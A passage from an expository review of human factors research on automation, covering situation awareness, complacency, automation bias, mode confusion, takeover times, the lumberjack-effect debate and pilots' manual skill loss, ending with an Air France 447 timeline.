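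Researchers usually measure awareness by freezing a simulation and asking questions. Kaber and Endsley did this with 30 university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In two ten-minute trials, the simulation stopped three times at random moments, and the students answered questions about its current state, what that state meant and what would happen next. In two other trials, control returned to the students three times, for a minute each time. Scoring the answers against the simulator's record avoids relying on people's opinions of how aware they were. But the method tests memory, and an experienced operator may not memorise a reading she can find in two seconds.

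Some specialists doubted that situation awareness explained anything. In Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a conference proceedings, Charles Billings of Ohio State University called it an abstraction and warned against using it to explain errors. If investigators infer from a crew's mistake that the crew had lost awareness, they cannot then cite lost awareness as the cause of the mistake. A freeze test partly avoids this circularity because researchers score awareness separately from the performance they want to explain. Billings accepted that they could measure what an operator knew at a given moment.

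He also described how to decide who should fix a gap in awareness. If operators regularly miss information available on their displays, the fault lies in their training or in how the displays present it. If the displays lack the information, the designer has to supply it. In the invented plant, training would not help if no screen showed the valve position.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether lost awareness slows people down when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, made anywhere from none to all of the decisions. When it failed, participants had to decide by themselves. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness.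 Participants using the automation still knew the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the delay was the change from active to passive processing. A person who receives a recommendation can read the facts without relating them to one another, as choosing a route would require. Skill decay is an unlikely explanation because Arthur and colleagues found that people lose almost no skill within a day of training. However, the result comes from a simple laboratory task, so the size of the delay is a poor guide to delays in a real plant.

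Professionals show a similar effect. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews two studies of air traffic controllers who watched traffic without directing it. In one, the controllers were poor at detecting aircraft on conflicting paths. In the other, they were slower to answer questions about the traffic, and they recalled less of it as the number of aircraft grew.

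Operators can lose awareness within minutes, at a rate that depends on how fast the process changes. The plant operator has missed almost nothing at 2:10 p.m. but most of the fault by 4:30. A colleague who had followed the valve could restore her awareness with a short briefing, but a briefing would not restore a decayed skill. Better displays can also help. A presentation hosted by NASA recommends transparency, or showing operators what the automation is doing, to preserve awareness without giving up the benefits of automation. For this fault, a display of the remaining cooling capacity might be enough.

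### Failing to keep watching

An operator may have the valve trend on her screen all afternoon without taking it in. Vigilance, the ability to keep detecting rare and unpredictable signals, declines with time on the task. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited refers to this decline. Mind wandering, when thoughts drift to something unrelated to the task, can begin at any moment. According to Gouraud and colleagues, estimates of how much time people spend this way range from 24% to 60%, partly because the studies covered very different activities.

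Pilots' minds wander too. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew a landing approach in a simulator and answered occasional questions about what they were thinking. Their thoughts strayed more when the automation did more of the flying and they weren't interacting with it. The automation had freed them to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters.

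People also take in less of what they are looking at when their minds wander. Brain recordings during mind wandering show more alpha waves, a rhythm associated with suppressed processing, over the visual areas. One theory is that this loss reinforces itself: an operator who notices less understands the process less well, so the displays mean less to her and hold her attention less.

Researchers disagree about why attention fails. Much vigilance research treats monitoring as stressful, demanding work that exhausts people. Gouraud and colleagues argue that exhaustion does not explain why thoughts wander more when a task is easy and familiar, and they suspect boredom. Rest would help an exhausted operator, but a bored one needs something relevant to do, so a company that misjudges the cause may make the problem worse, for example by giving a bored operator a quiet afternoon.

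It is uncertain how often these lapses matter in real operations. Gouraud and colleagues report that Mosier and colleagues searched a NASA database of aviation incident reports and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the cases where they suspected over-reliance on automation. People file these reports voluntarily, usually after something has gone wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often attention lapses on ordinary flights.

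Unlike a decayed skill, attention can return instantly. An alarm set to sound when the valve passed 80% would bring the operator's attention back to the reactor at 4 p.m., and she would still have her full ability to deal with the fault. But she would not know what she had missed since 2 p.m., so a few minutes' lapse in attention can leave a much longer gap in awareness.

### Complacency and automation bias

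The plant might also have a diagnostic program that has flagged every clogged filter for two years. The operator, busy starting up another unit, does not check the valve because the program has raised no warning. This is complacency, which means checking automation less than it needs. At 5 p.m. the temperature begins to rise, and the program wrongly diagnoses a faulty temperature sensor. She accepts the diagnosis even though a second sensor shows the same rise. This is automation bias, a term that also covers her earlier failure to notice what the program did not flag.

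Gouraud and colleagues describe the first experimental evidence of complacency, a 1993 study by Parasuraman and colleagues. Participants without flying experience used a simplified flight simulator with three tasks: steering, managing fuel and watching the engine instruments for failures. When they did all three by hand, they detected more than 70% of the engine failures. When automation monitored the instruments and participants had to catch the failures it missed, their detection rate fell substantially. The drop disappeared when watching the automation was their only task. They could evidently spot the failures, but gave the automated task too little attention when they had other work to do.

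Operators are partly right to give reliable equipment less attention. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use, or about once in 1,100 years of continuous running. An operator who constantly checked such a system would neglect equipment that fails far more often. Complacency is dangerous because, during years of normal service, an operator gets no sign that she has begun to check too little.

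Kaber and Endsley describe a 1987 crash at Detroit in which the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off with the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed, in the wrong position. The crew relied on an automatic warning instead of checking the setting themselves, and the warning failed. Only one person on board survived. Setting the flaps is routine, so a lack of flying skill is a poor explanation for the error.

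Experience offers little protection against complacency or automation bias. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency in experts as well as beginners, concluding that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it. Their resistance to practice and training is the clearest difference from skill decay, which practice does repair. An operator who is excellent at diagnosing faults can still fail to try when the program has already produced an answer.

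The way automation fails also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people use a faultless diagnostic aid in a process-control simulation until they depended on it. The researchers then removed the aid for one group and had it give wrong advice to another. Both groups did worse, but wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more. People who lose an aid at least know that they have to diagnose the fault themselves.

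Complacency probably takes weeks or months of reliable service to develop in a plant, although experimenters can produce it in a single session. Some kinds of training reduce it but don't prevent it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that people who had met a few automation failures during training checked the automation's advice more thoroughly, but this might not be enough to stop them following wrong advice. It is more direct to require that nobody act on a diagnosis before comparing it with an independent reading, which in the invented plant would mean looking at the second sensor.

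### Automation surprises

The operator may also misunderstand the controller. Many automatic systems have several modes, which are settings that change what an input does or what a reading means. An autopilot, for example, may hold an altitude in one mode and a rate of descent in another. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) defines mode confusion as a crew acting on a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in.

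A possible case is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. In a presentation on automation, Endsley suggests that the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 150 knots, 3.3 degrees corresponds to less than 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as intended. The pilots could have flown either descent correctly by hand, but according to Gouraud and colleagues, the display did not show the unit, which appeared only on the selection button.

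Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Billings called the resulting events automation surprises. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) explains that a surprise begins with a gap between what people think the automation will do and what it is set up to do. The gap can come from a wrong entry or from an indirect mode change, in which the system, without a direct command, switches modes because of its own logic, its sensors or its interpretation of an earlier input.

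Crews generally discovered the gap when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that showed the state of the automation. By then they had lost some of the time available for recovery. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users don't fully understand it, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

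All three conditions can occur in the reactor. When the cooling valve is fully open, the controller switches to a second mode and holds the temperature by reducing the flow of fresh chemicals into the tank. Only a small label on the screen changes. The operator correctly suspects a restriction and opens a backup cooling line, expecting the temperature to fall. The extra cooling works, but the controller responds by feeding in more chemicals, so the reading stays at 80°C. She concludes that the backup line is blocked too and closes it. The tank now contains more unreacted material than before and has less cooling.

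She could have held this wrong model of the controller since her first week. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, partly because of pressure to shorten training. Ordinary work may never expose the gaps in what people know, since a wrong model often predicts the same behaviour as a right one on a normal day. An earlier study, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), found such gaps among pilots who regularly used the flight management system, the computer that plans and follows an aircraft's route.

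A wrong mental model of the automation can therefore last for years and cause trouble within seconds of a mode change. This problem differs from skill decay because the operator may never have had the knowledge, and controlling the reactor by hand would not teach it. She needs practice with the controller in its unusual modes and a display that makes mode changes obvious. According to Woods and Sarter, most surprises have no serious consequences because people usually notice and correct them in time. The evidence comes mainly from cockpits, though Gouraud and colleagues cite a study in which power plant operators generally avoided the higher levels of automation because they did not know what the automation was doing.

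### How long does it take to rebuild awareness?

Most measurements of takeover time come from automated driving. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself in a simulator while the person behind the wheel reads or plays a game. The researchers then signal the driver to take over and time the first deliberate movement of the brake or steering wheel. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of just under three seconds. People responded faster in more urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device. The average therefore depends partly on how much time the experimenters allowed.

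An operator's first movement is also only the start of a takeover. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain steady control of their steering, so a driver could brake within three seconds and still be steering poorly half a minute later.

Even the longer takeover times for drivers do not apply to a plant or a grid. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen and usually chooses between braking and steering. An operator has to work out the state of a reactor or a transmission network from many screens, and also needs its history. A valve that is 90% open could mean a high production rate or a clogged filter, and only the trend over the past few hours shows which. The response is also harder to choose, and its effect on the process may take many minutes to appear, whereas a driver feels the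 car slow down at once.

Bainbridge's operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early, which suggests a more realistic time scale for a plant. But they were preparing for a calm handover, and nobody was timing them. In an emergency, an operator might need less time because she looks only at the part of the plant in trouble, or more because alarms and telephone calls interrupt her.

Suppose the controller in the invented plant has no second mode and hands over to the operator at 5 p.m. The temperature then rises by half a degree a minute and after 30 minutes reaches 95°C, when the reaction can no longer be stopped. If the operator needs 20 minutes to work out what has happened and another 15 to bring the backup line into service, she is five minutes too late, even though she made no mistake. An alarm at 4 p.m., when the valve reached 80%, would have given her 90 minutes.

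She can also act before she understands the fault. Stopping the flow of chemicals would slow the heating whatever its cause and give her more time to find the restriction. Operators who have a safe holding action like this need less awareness when they take over. A grid crew has fewer such actions because a grid has to keep running.

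## Do people cope worse with failures when more is automated?

Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, and his colleagues think so. They named the pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defines the effect as two predictions. While automation works, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves results and lowers the operator's workload. When the automation fails, people who had more of it perform worse than people who had less, because they have lost track of the process.

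In the chemical reactor with the clogged filter, one program displays how much cooling capacity is left, and another finds the clog and opens the backup line by itself. If the effect is real, the operator with the second program has an easier job than the operator with the first while the program works, but a harder one when it fails. A full test has to compare at least two degrees of automation and measure performance both in normal running and after a failure.

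### Combining 18 studies

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies selected from the experiments available in 2013. To be included, a study had to vary the degree of automation, measure performance on the automated task, and measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before one.

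Both predictions held. With more automation, routine performance clearly improved, and workload fell, though less consistently. Situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

The method shows the direction of these effects better than their size. Jamieson and Skraaning explain in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that it ranks each study's conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, and treats outcomes as tied unless they differ significantly. Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, then measures how well the two rankings agree.

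Suppose three groups use aids with low, medium and high degrees of automation, and after the aids fail they correctly diagnose 80%, 76% and 50% of faults. If only the last figure differs significantly from the others, the first two count as tied and tau is −0.82. Tau would be the same if the last group had diagnosed 70% or 10%, provided the difference was still significant. If the study had too few participants for any difference to reach significance, it would count as showing no effect.

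Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, also objected to the choice of participants. Only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. These four supplied 12 correlations, ten of which were zero. The other two concerned routine performance and were in opposite directions. Wickens and colleagues agree that the lack of real operators is a drawback. But the ten zeros are weak evidence against the effect, because some of these studies were tiny. One had six participants, and another had three per condition.

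### An aid that diagnosed faults and then failed

In 2012, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch published one of the clearest laboratory tests of this question. They used AutoCAMS, which simulates a spacecraft cabin's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a component fails, such as when a valve sticks or a sensor gives false readings. The participants, engineering students, had to find and repair each fault while keeping the cabin habitable. They also did side tasks, which measured how much attention they had to spare.

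One group worked without help. Each of the other three had an aid of a different degree:

- The simplest aid named the fault.
- The next also listed the steps of the repair.
- The most automated aid could carry out those steps as well.

While the aids worked, all three aided groups did better than the unaided group on the main task and the side tasks, and reported less workload. The size of the benefit depended on the degree of automation. When the aid was no longer available, only the group with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work.

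The researchers also had the aid give a wrong diagnosis. Some participants followed it without checking the readings properly, and the degree of automation made no difference to this. Choosing a less automated aid may therefore protect operators' ability to work without it, but not their ability to spot its mistakes.

A second experiment in the same paper examined how this automation bias develops. Experiencing failures changed participants' behaviour more than using an aid that worked. Some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis because they did not check all the relevant readings. Others noticed a reading that contradicted the aid but discounted it, and others looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

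Lost awareness may not fully explain the trouble with manual work. The students had only recently learned the task, and those with the most automated aid practised the repairs less than the others, so they may have been less skilled by the time they lost the aid. There is also some evidence for lost awareness. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, cite a 2009 experiment by Röttger, Bali and Manzey in which operators consulted information less often when they had more automated support. An operator who checks fewer readings has less information to use when the aid fails.

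### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) examines whether the pattern holds for professionals. It analyses data from a 2002 experiment in which licensed nuclear crews worked in a full-scope simulator. The experiment took place at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, and was not designed to test the lumberjack effect.

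Nuclear crews do much of their work from written procedures, and the automation was a computerised procedure system that could take over part of following them. Eight crews each worked under four conditions, one manual and three increasingly automated. The researchers described each condition by how much it automated each of the four stages, from gathering information to carrying out an action.

Each scenario began with a periodic test of the pressure relief system. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the large relief valves closed after them. One pilot valve failed, which left its relief valve stuck open. The procedure's next step required that relief valve to be closed, so the automation could not proceed. The crew was expected to close a separate block valve in the same line.

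A second fault, such as a leak or a stopped cooling pump, then activated the relief system, and the stuck valve let coolant escape and the temperature fall. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the open valve caused trouble again. Each of the scenario's four versions had a different stuck valve and a different second fault.

| Measure | Lumberjack prediction for more automation | Result |
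|---|---|---|
| Response time after the failure | Slower | No reliable change |
| Task performance after the failure | Worse | No reliable change |
| Workload | Lower | No reliable change |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |

The operators' own ratings were less favourable. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation of the Halden results by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that operators rated cooperation between people and machine lower when more was automated. They also reported more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop. The effect on the cooperation ratings was larger than the effect on awareness (0.41 against 0.30 on a measure of the share of variation that a condition accounts for).

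Jamieson and Skraaning describe two further simulator studies that did not show the predicted loss. In an experiment at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. A process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to fall out of the loop. The researchers also searched the performance scores, logs, videos and interviews for signs of trouble. They identified 17 probable episodes, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

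### The objections to the nuclear test

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the plant had failed but the procedure system had not. In their view, a proper failure would involve the procedure system suddenly becoming unavailable, suggesting a wrong step or not reporting a critical condition. An aid that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve if the aid itself keeps working.

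This objection is strong but incomplete. The procedure system stopped being useful when the valve stuck, and the crew had to continue without its guidance. But it stopped visibly and gave the crew no false information. The result therefore applies to automation that halts at an obvious obstacle. It is poor evidence about automation that becomes unavailable during a task or gives bad advice, as it did for the AutoCAMS participants.

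The measure of awareness is also doubtful. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight process parameters, such as pressure or temperature, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. A good score could therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant. Because operators gave their ratings after the scenario, the ratings could also miss a misunderstanding that the crew had midway through and later corrected.

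Jamieson and Skraaning answered that process control has no fully validated measure of awareness, and that stopping a realistic exercise to ask questions would disturb the work. They also noted that Onnasch's meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures. These are reasonable defences of the choice, but ratings of importance still do not measure what operators knew when the valve stuck, so the finding that awareness rose is the least secure result of the experiment.

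Wickens and colleagues also objected that, with only eight crews, differences in performance could easily be real but too small to detect. The two researchers responded by adding equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that the larger dataset had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed, and it again showed no effect on response time or task performance. A large loss is therefore unlikely in these scenarios, though a small one remains possible.

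The crews may also have become used to the problem. Every scenario included a stuck valve, so it is unlikely to have surprised them by the fourth. Merlo and colleagues found in 2000 that people often detect a first automation failure poorly and later ones better. However, not all the Halden crews discovered that the block valve would solve the problem, and some that did were slow to use it again when circumstances changed.

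Another objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, the first half of the lumberjack effect, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during failures. Wickens and colleagues also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' ratings too easily. The two researchers replied that people may rate automation badly because it is new to them or because they dislike it. That is possible, but experienced operators who report losing touch with a procedure may have noticed a risk that did not affect their performance in these scenarios.

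Researchers disagree partly about how general the lumberjack effect is meant to be. If the claim is that it occurs with all automation, a few good experiments that don't find it are enough to refute the claim. If the claim is only that automation makes poor performance after a failure more likely, a single null result changes little, and researchers need to find out which conditions raise or lower the risk. The second claim is more plausible, but it gives designers less guidance until those conditions are known.

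Designers also have to be able to tell how automated a plant is, which can be difficult. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 1998 experiment and tried to rank its six nuclear scenarios by how many automatic devices had been active and how long each had run. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula. They also cite an FAA working group's report that several airlines trained pilots in fixed levels of automation but later abandoned those levels, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not form a single scale.

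### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument over the stuck valve led to a wider exchange in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2024. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which drew fifteen commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson argued that some definitions of automation failure are too narrow and others too broad.

Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three main categories of failure, which the invented reactor can illustrate. An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself that removes a function, as when the temperature controller loses power. A systemic failure arises from the way connected parts behave in a particular situation, as when the controller works as designed but hides a clogged filter by opening the cooling valve further. The third category is a breakdown in the interaction between person and machine, as when the controller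 changes to another mode without making this clear to the operator. The researchers separately listed mistakes by people and organisations, such as inadequate training.

Experiments have covered these categories unevenly. In their commentary, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that used systemic failures. Most of the studies tested a narrow range of takeovers, while real accidents are more varied.

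Other contributors proposed different ways to define or classify automation failure. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification based on the division of human work into skills, rules and knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that specialists should focus on what the display conveys, since automation can work as designed and still contribute to an accident. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, placed failures within a larger system of several people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the concept as the system's boundaries expand, and saw benefits in keeping several definitions.

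Supporters of the lumberjack effect have also used broad definitions of failure. A 2021 presentation on the effect, published by the US National Academies, included hardware faults such as a stuck hydraulic valve, software faults, and cases where automation does not do what the person expects. The stuck relief valve at Halden would arguably qualify. A broad definition is useful for choosing realistic exercises, but it makes the effect harder to test, because automation that visibly stops places very different demands on an operator than automation that gives a plausible wrong answer. Researchers can avoid much confusion by stating which function was lost and what the operator could see at the time.

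### Rail signallers during a disruption

In a 2015 experiment, Balfe and colleagues studied rail signallers, who decide which train may use which section of track and in what order trains pass through a junction. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, worked on a training simulator of the area they normally controlled.

The signallers ran the same half-hour of the timetable three times, each time with a different degree of automation. In the manual condition, they set every route. In the middle condition, they could set up fixed routes that the system repeated for each arriving train. In the most automated condition, software used the timetable to set the routes and resolved conflicts between trains. Fifteen minutes into each run, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed. The signallers rated their workload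 from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

| Degree of automation | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Score for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (manual) | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Medium (fixed routes) | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| High (automatic route setting) | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Signallers scored significantly better in both automated conditions than under manual control. High automation gave the most consistent results, but it was not significantly better than medium automation, and two signallers did best with the fixed routes.

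Workload rose most in the most automated condition, by almost two points compared with about one in the others, although workload there was still the lowest. The signallers had been watching passively, and now had to work out where the trains were and guide them around the closed platform. They also had to block certain routes by placing electronic reminders on the track diagram, because the software could not be relied on to make the right decisions during the disruption. The automation kept setting routes elsewhere in the area, which saved them work.

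This supports the prediction for routine conditions and suggests that re-engaging with the process takes effort. It does not test the prediction for failures. The simulator gave only one score per run, so the researchers could not separate performance before the closure from performance after it. They did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated tool for measuring it in signalling. The closure was also announced and the automation stayed on, two advantages that operators in a forced takeover may lack.

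### Hours in a simulator and years on shift

The experiments are good evidence that well-designed automation improves routine performance. In the laboratory, however, people with little experience often cope worse with an aid's failure when the aid is highly automated. Nobody has convincingly shown the same effect in professional crews, but the studies of professionals are too few, and the failures they tested too mild, to rule it out. A company that plans to automate diagnosis or decisions should therefore test its own operators both with the aid switched off and with the aid giving a wrong answer.

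None of these experiments tests skill decay. The nuclear and rail sessions lasted minutes or hours, long enough for people to lose track of a process but not to lose a skill built up over years. The same crews also worked at every degree of automation, so comparing the conditions could not reveal any skill they had already lost on the job.

To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare crews who had used highly automated equipment for years with similar crews who had kept doing the work themselves, and have both work without the automation. The Halden crews coped with a stuck valve after half an hour of automated testing, so researchers cannot use their results to predict how they would cope after five years in which software had run every test and closed every stuck valve.

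## What does aviation show about skill loss and takeover?

Researchers have measured unaided performance better in pilots than in any other operators. Pilots must regularly train and take licence checks in full-scope simulators, which record how far an aircraft strays from its intended path. The pilots also have years of experience with highly automated flying, which the participants in most laboratory experiments lack.

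### Hand control and the thinking behind it

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handled navigation. A second pilot, who worked for the researchers, did any task he was given but offered no advice.

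To test manual flying, the researchers removed the autopilot and then also the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both off. Even so, during the arrival they left their assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was flying.

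The pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, the climb away from a runway when a crew cannot land. They made speed errors on 12 of 32 occasions with one of the two manual set-ups and on only 2 with the other, though the paper's table and text differ on which set-up was worse. Casner and colleagues judged that these skills were rusty but largely intact.

The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer and its map. They had all learned to do this in their initial training, but none had kept up the skill.

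| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error. Nearly all of them could still operate the beacon equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

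The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce them. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Eleven checked another altimeter, but 12 followed the faulty one away from their assigned altitude. In the last test, every airspeed reading was wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. (In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.) Half the pilots solved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the others had between 4 and 13. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better.

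Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so their conclusion that some skills had survived and others had faded assumes that the pilots were once good at all of them. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people in instrument flying and tested them both before and after four months without flying. Well-learned hand control held up, while memory for procedures deteriorated significantly. This agreement makes the 2014 interpretation more credible.

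Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots keep their navigation skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). But these pilots might have made more errors because they were paying less attention that day, regardless of how much skill they had kept over the years.

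### Recent practice against total experience

Two larger studies compared pilots who had recently done different amounts of manual flying. Ebbatson, in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009; published with colleagues as a journal article in 2010), tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. The pilots flew an approach through cloud in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. At the end they could not see the runway and had to climb away.

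Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but notably weak. Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed. The correlation was 0.44 in size after allowing for total hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences in airspeed control. Years spent on less automated aircraft made some difference to how smoothly the pilots worked the controls, but none to how accurately the aircraft held its path or speed.

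Ebbatson derived 74 measures from the simulator's recordings. Twelve appeared related to recent practice at the threshold he used, compared with about four expected by chance alone. The airspeed result was among the strongest, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it. The differences between pilots may also have been larger than the test showed, because all of them had just passed a two-day licence check in the simulator.

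Haslbeck and Hoermann compared short-haul with long-haul crews in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They had 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline fly a precision approach without the autopilot or flight director, following two radio beams that mark the correct direction and angle of descent. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

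*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reports a second analysis of the same flights. Short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous month and long-haul pilots about three. The long-haul pilots had more total experience, averaging roughly 11,000 hours against 7,000. Yet in the most demanding part of the approach, between 1,000 and 270 feet, their average deviation from the beams was almost twice as large, at 0.29 dots (marks on the instrument's scale) compared with 0.15.

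These results seem to contradict Casner's finding that hand control survives, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers scored hand control. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, which is about two dots on an Airbus, so an average deviation of 0.29 dots would not count as an error. Recent practice may make a pilot measurably more precise without affecting whether the approach is safe. However, an average can hide a few very poor flights. In a third study, *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

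### What the correlations cannot separate

Haslbeck's long-haul pilots all flew the Airbus A340, and his short-haul pilots all flew the smaller, more agile A320. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that pilots cannot fly them by hand in exactly the same way, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the aircraft.

Ebbatson avoided this problem because his pilots all flew the same aircraft type. But they could partly choose how often to switch off the autopilot, and good pilots may enjoy flying by hand more. This matters less in Haslbeck's study, since how many landings a pilot makes depends mainly on the routes the airline flies. The studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

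Neither shows how much skill was lost. A pilot who flew by hand last week may perform better only because he or she is warmed up, and a rusty colleague might catch up after two or three approaches, as the returning typists did. To measure the loss, researchers would have to assign pilots different amounts of manual flying and test them before and after. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, still rely on these older simulator studies for their aviation evidence, and conclude that it does not establish whether a change in practice alters later unaided performance, or how long retraining takes to restore it. Data from everyday flying may not answer these questions soon, since a 2016 audit found the US regulator poorly placed to know how often pilots fly by hand.

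The pilots in these studies also knew they would be flying by hand. The results therefore describe unaided performance, which is only one part of a takeover.

### Air France 447, minute by minute

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. The *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, published by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, records 216 passengers and 12 crew. BEA later recovered the flight recorders and published its conclusions in the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The times below are in coordinated universal time.

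| Time | Event | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 02:02 | The captain leaves for his rest break, and two copilots fly the aircraft | Organisation: he leaves their roles partly implicit |
| 02:10:05 | Ice crystals block the speed probes. The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic throttle | Equipment |
| 02:10:06 to 02:10:50 | The pilot flying overcorrects a roll and pulls the nose up. The aircraft climbs steeply from 35,000 feet and slows down | Skill |
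| The same 45 seconds | Both copilots notice that the speed readings are wrong, but neither starts the procedure for it | Understanding |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound almost continuously for nearly a minute. The pilot flying keeps pulling back | Understanding |
| About 02:11:40 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the warning stops although the stall continues | Awareness, and the design of the warning |
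| 02:12 to 02:14 | The three pilots try to make sense of the readings. Nobody keeps the nose down for long enough | Understanding |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

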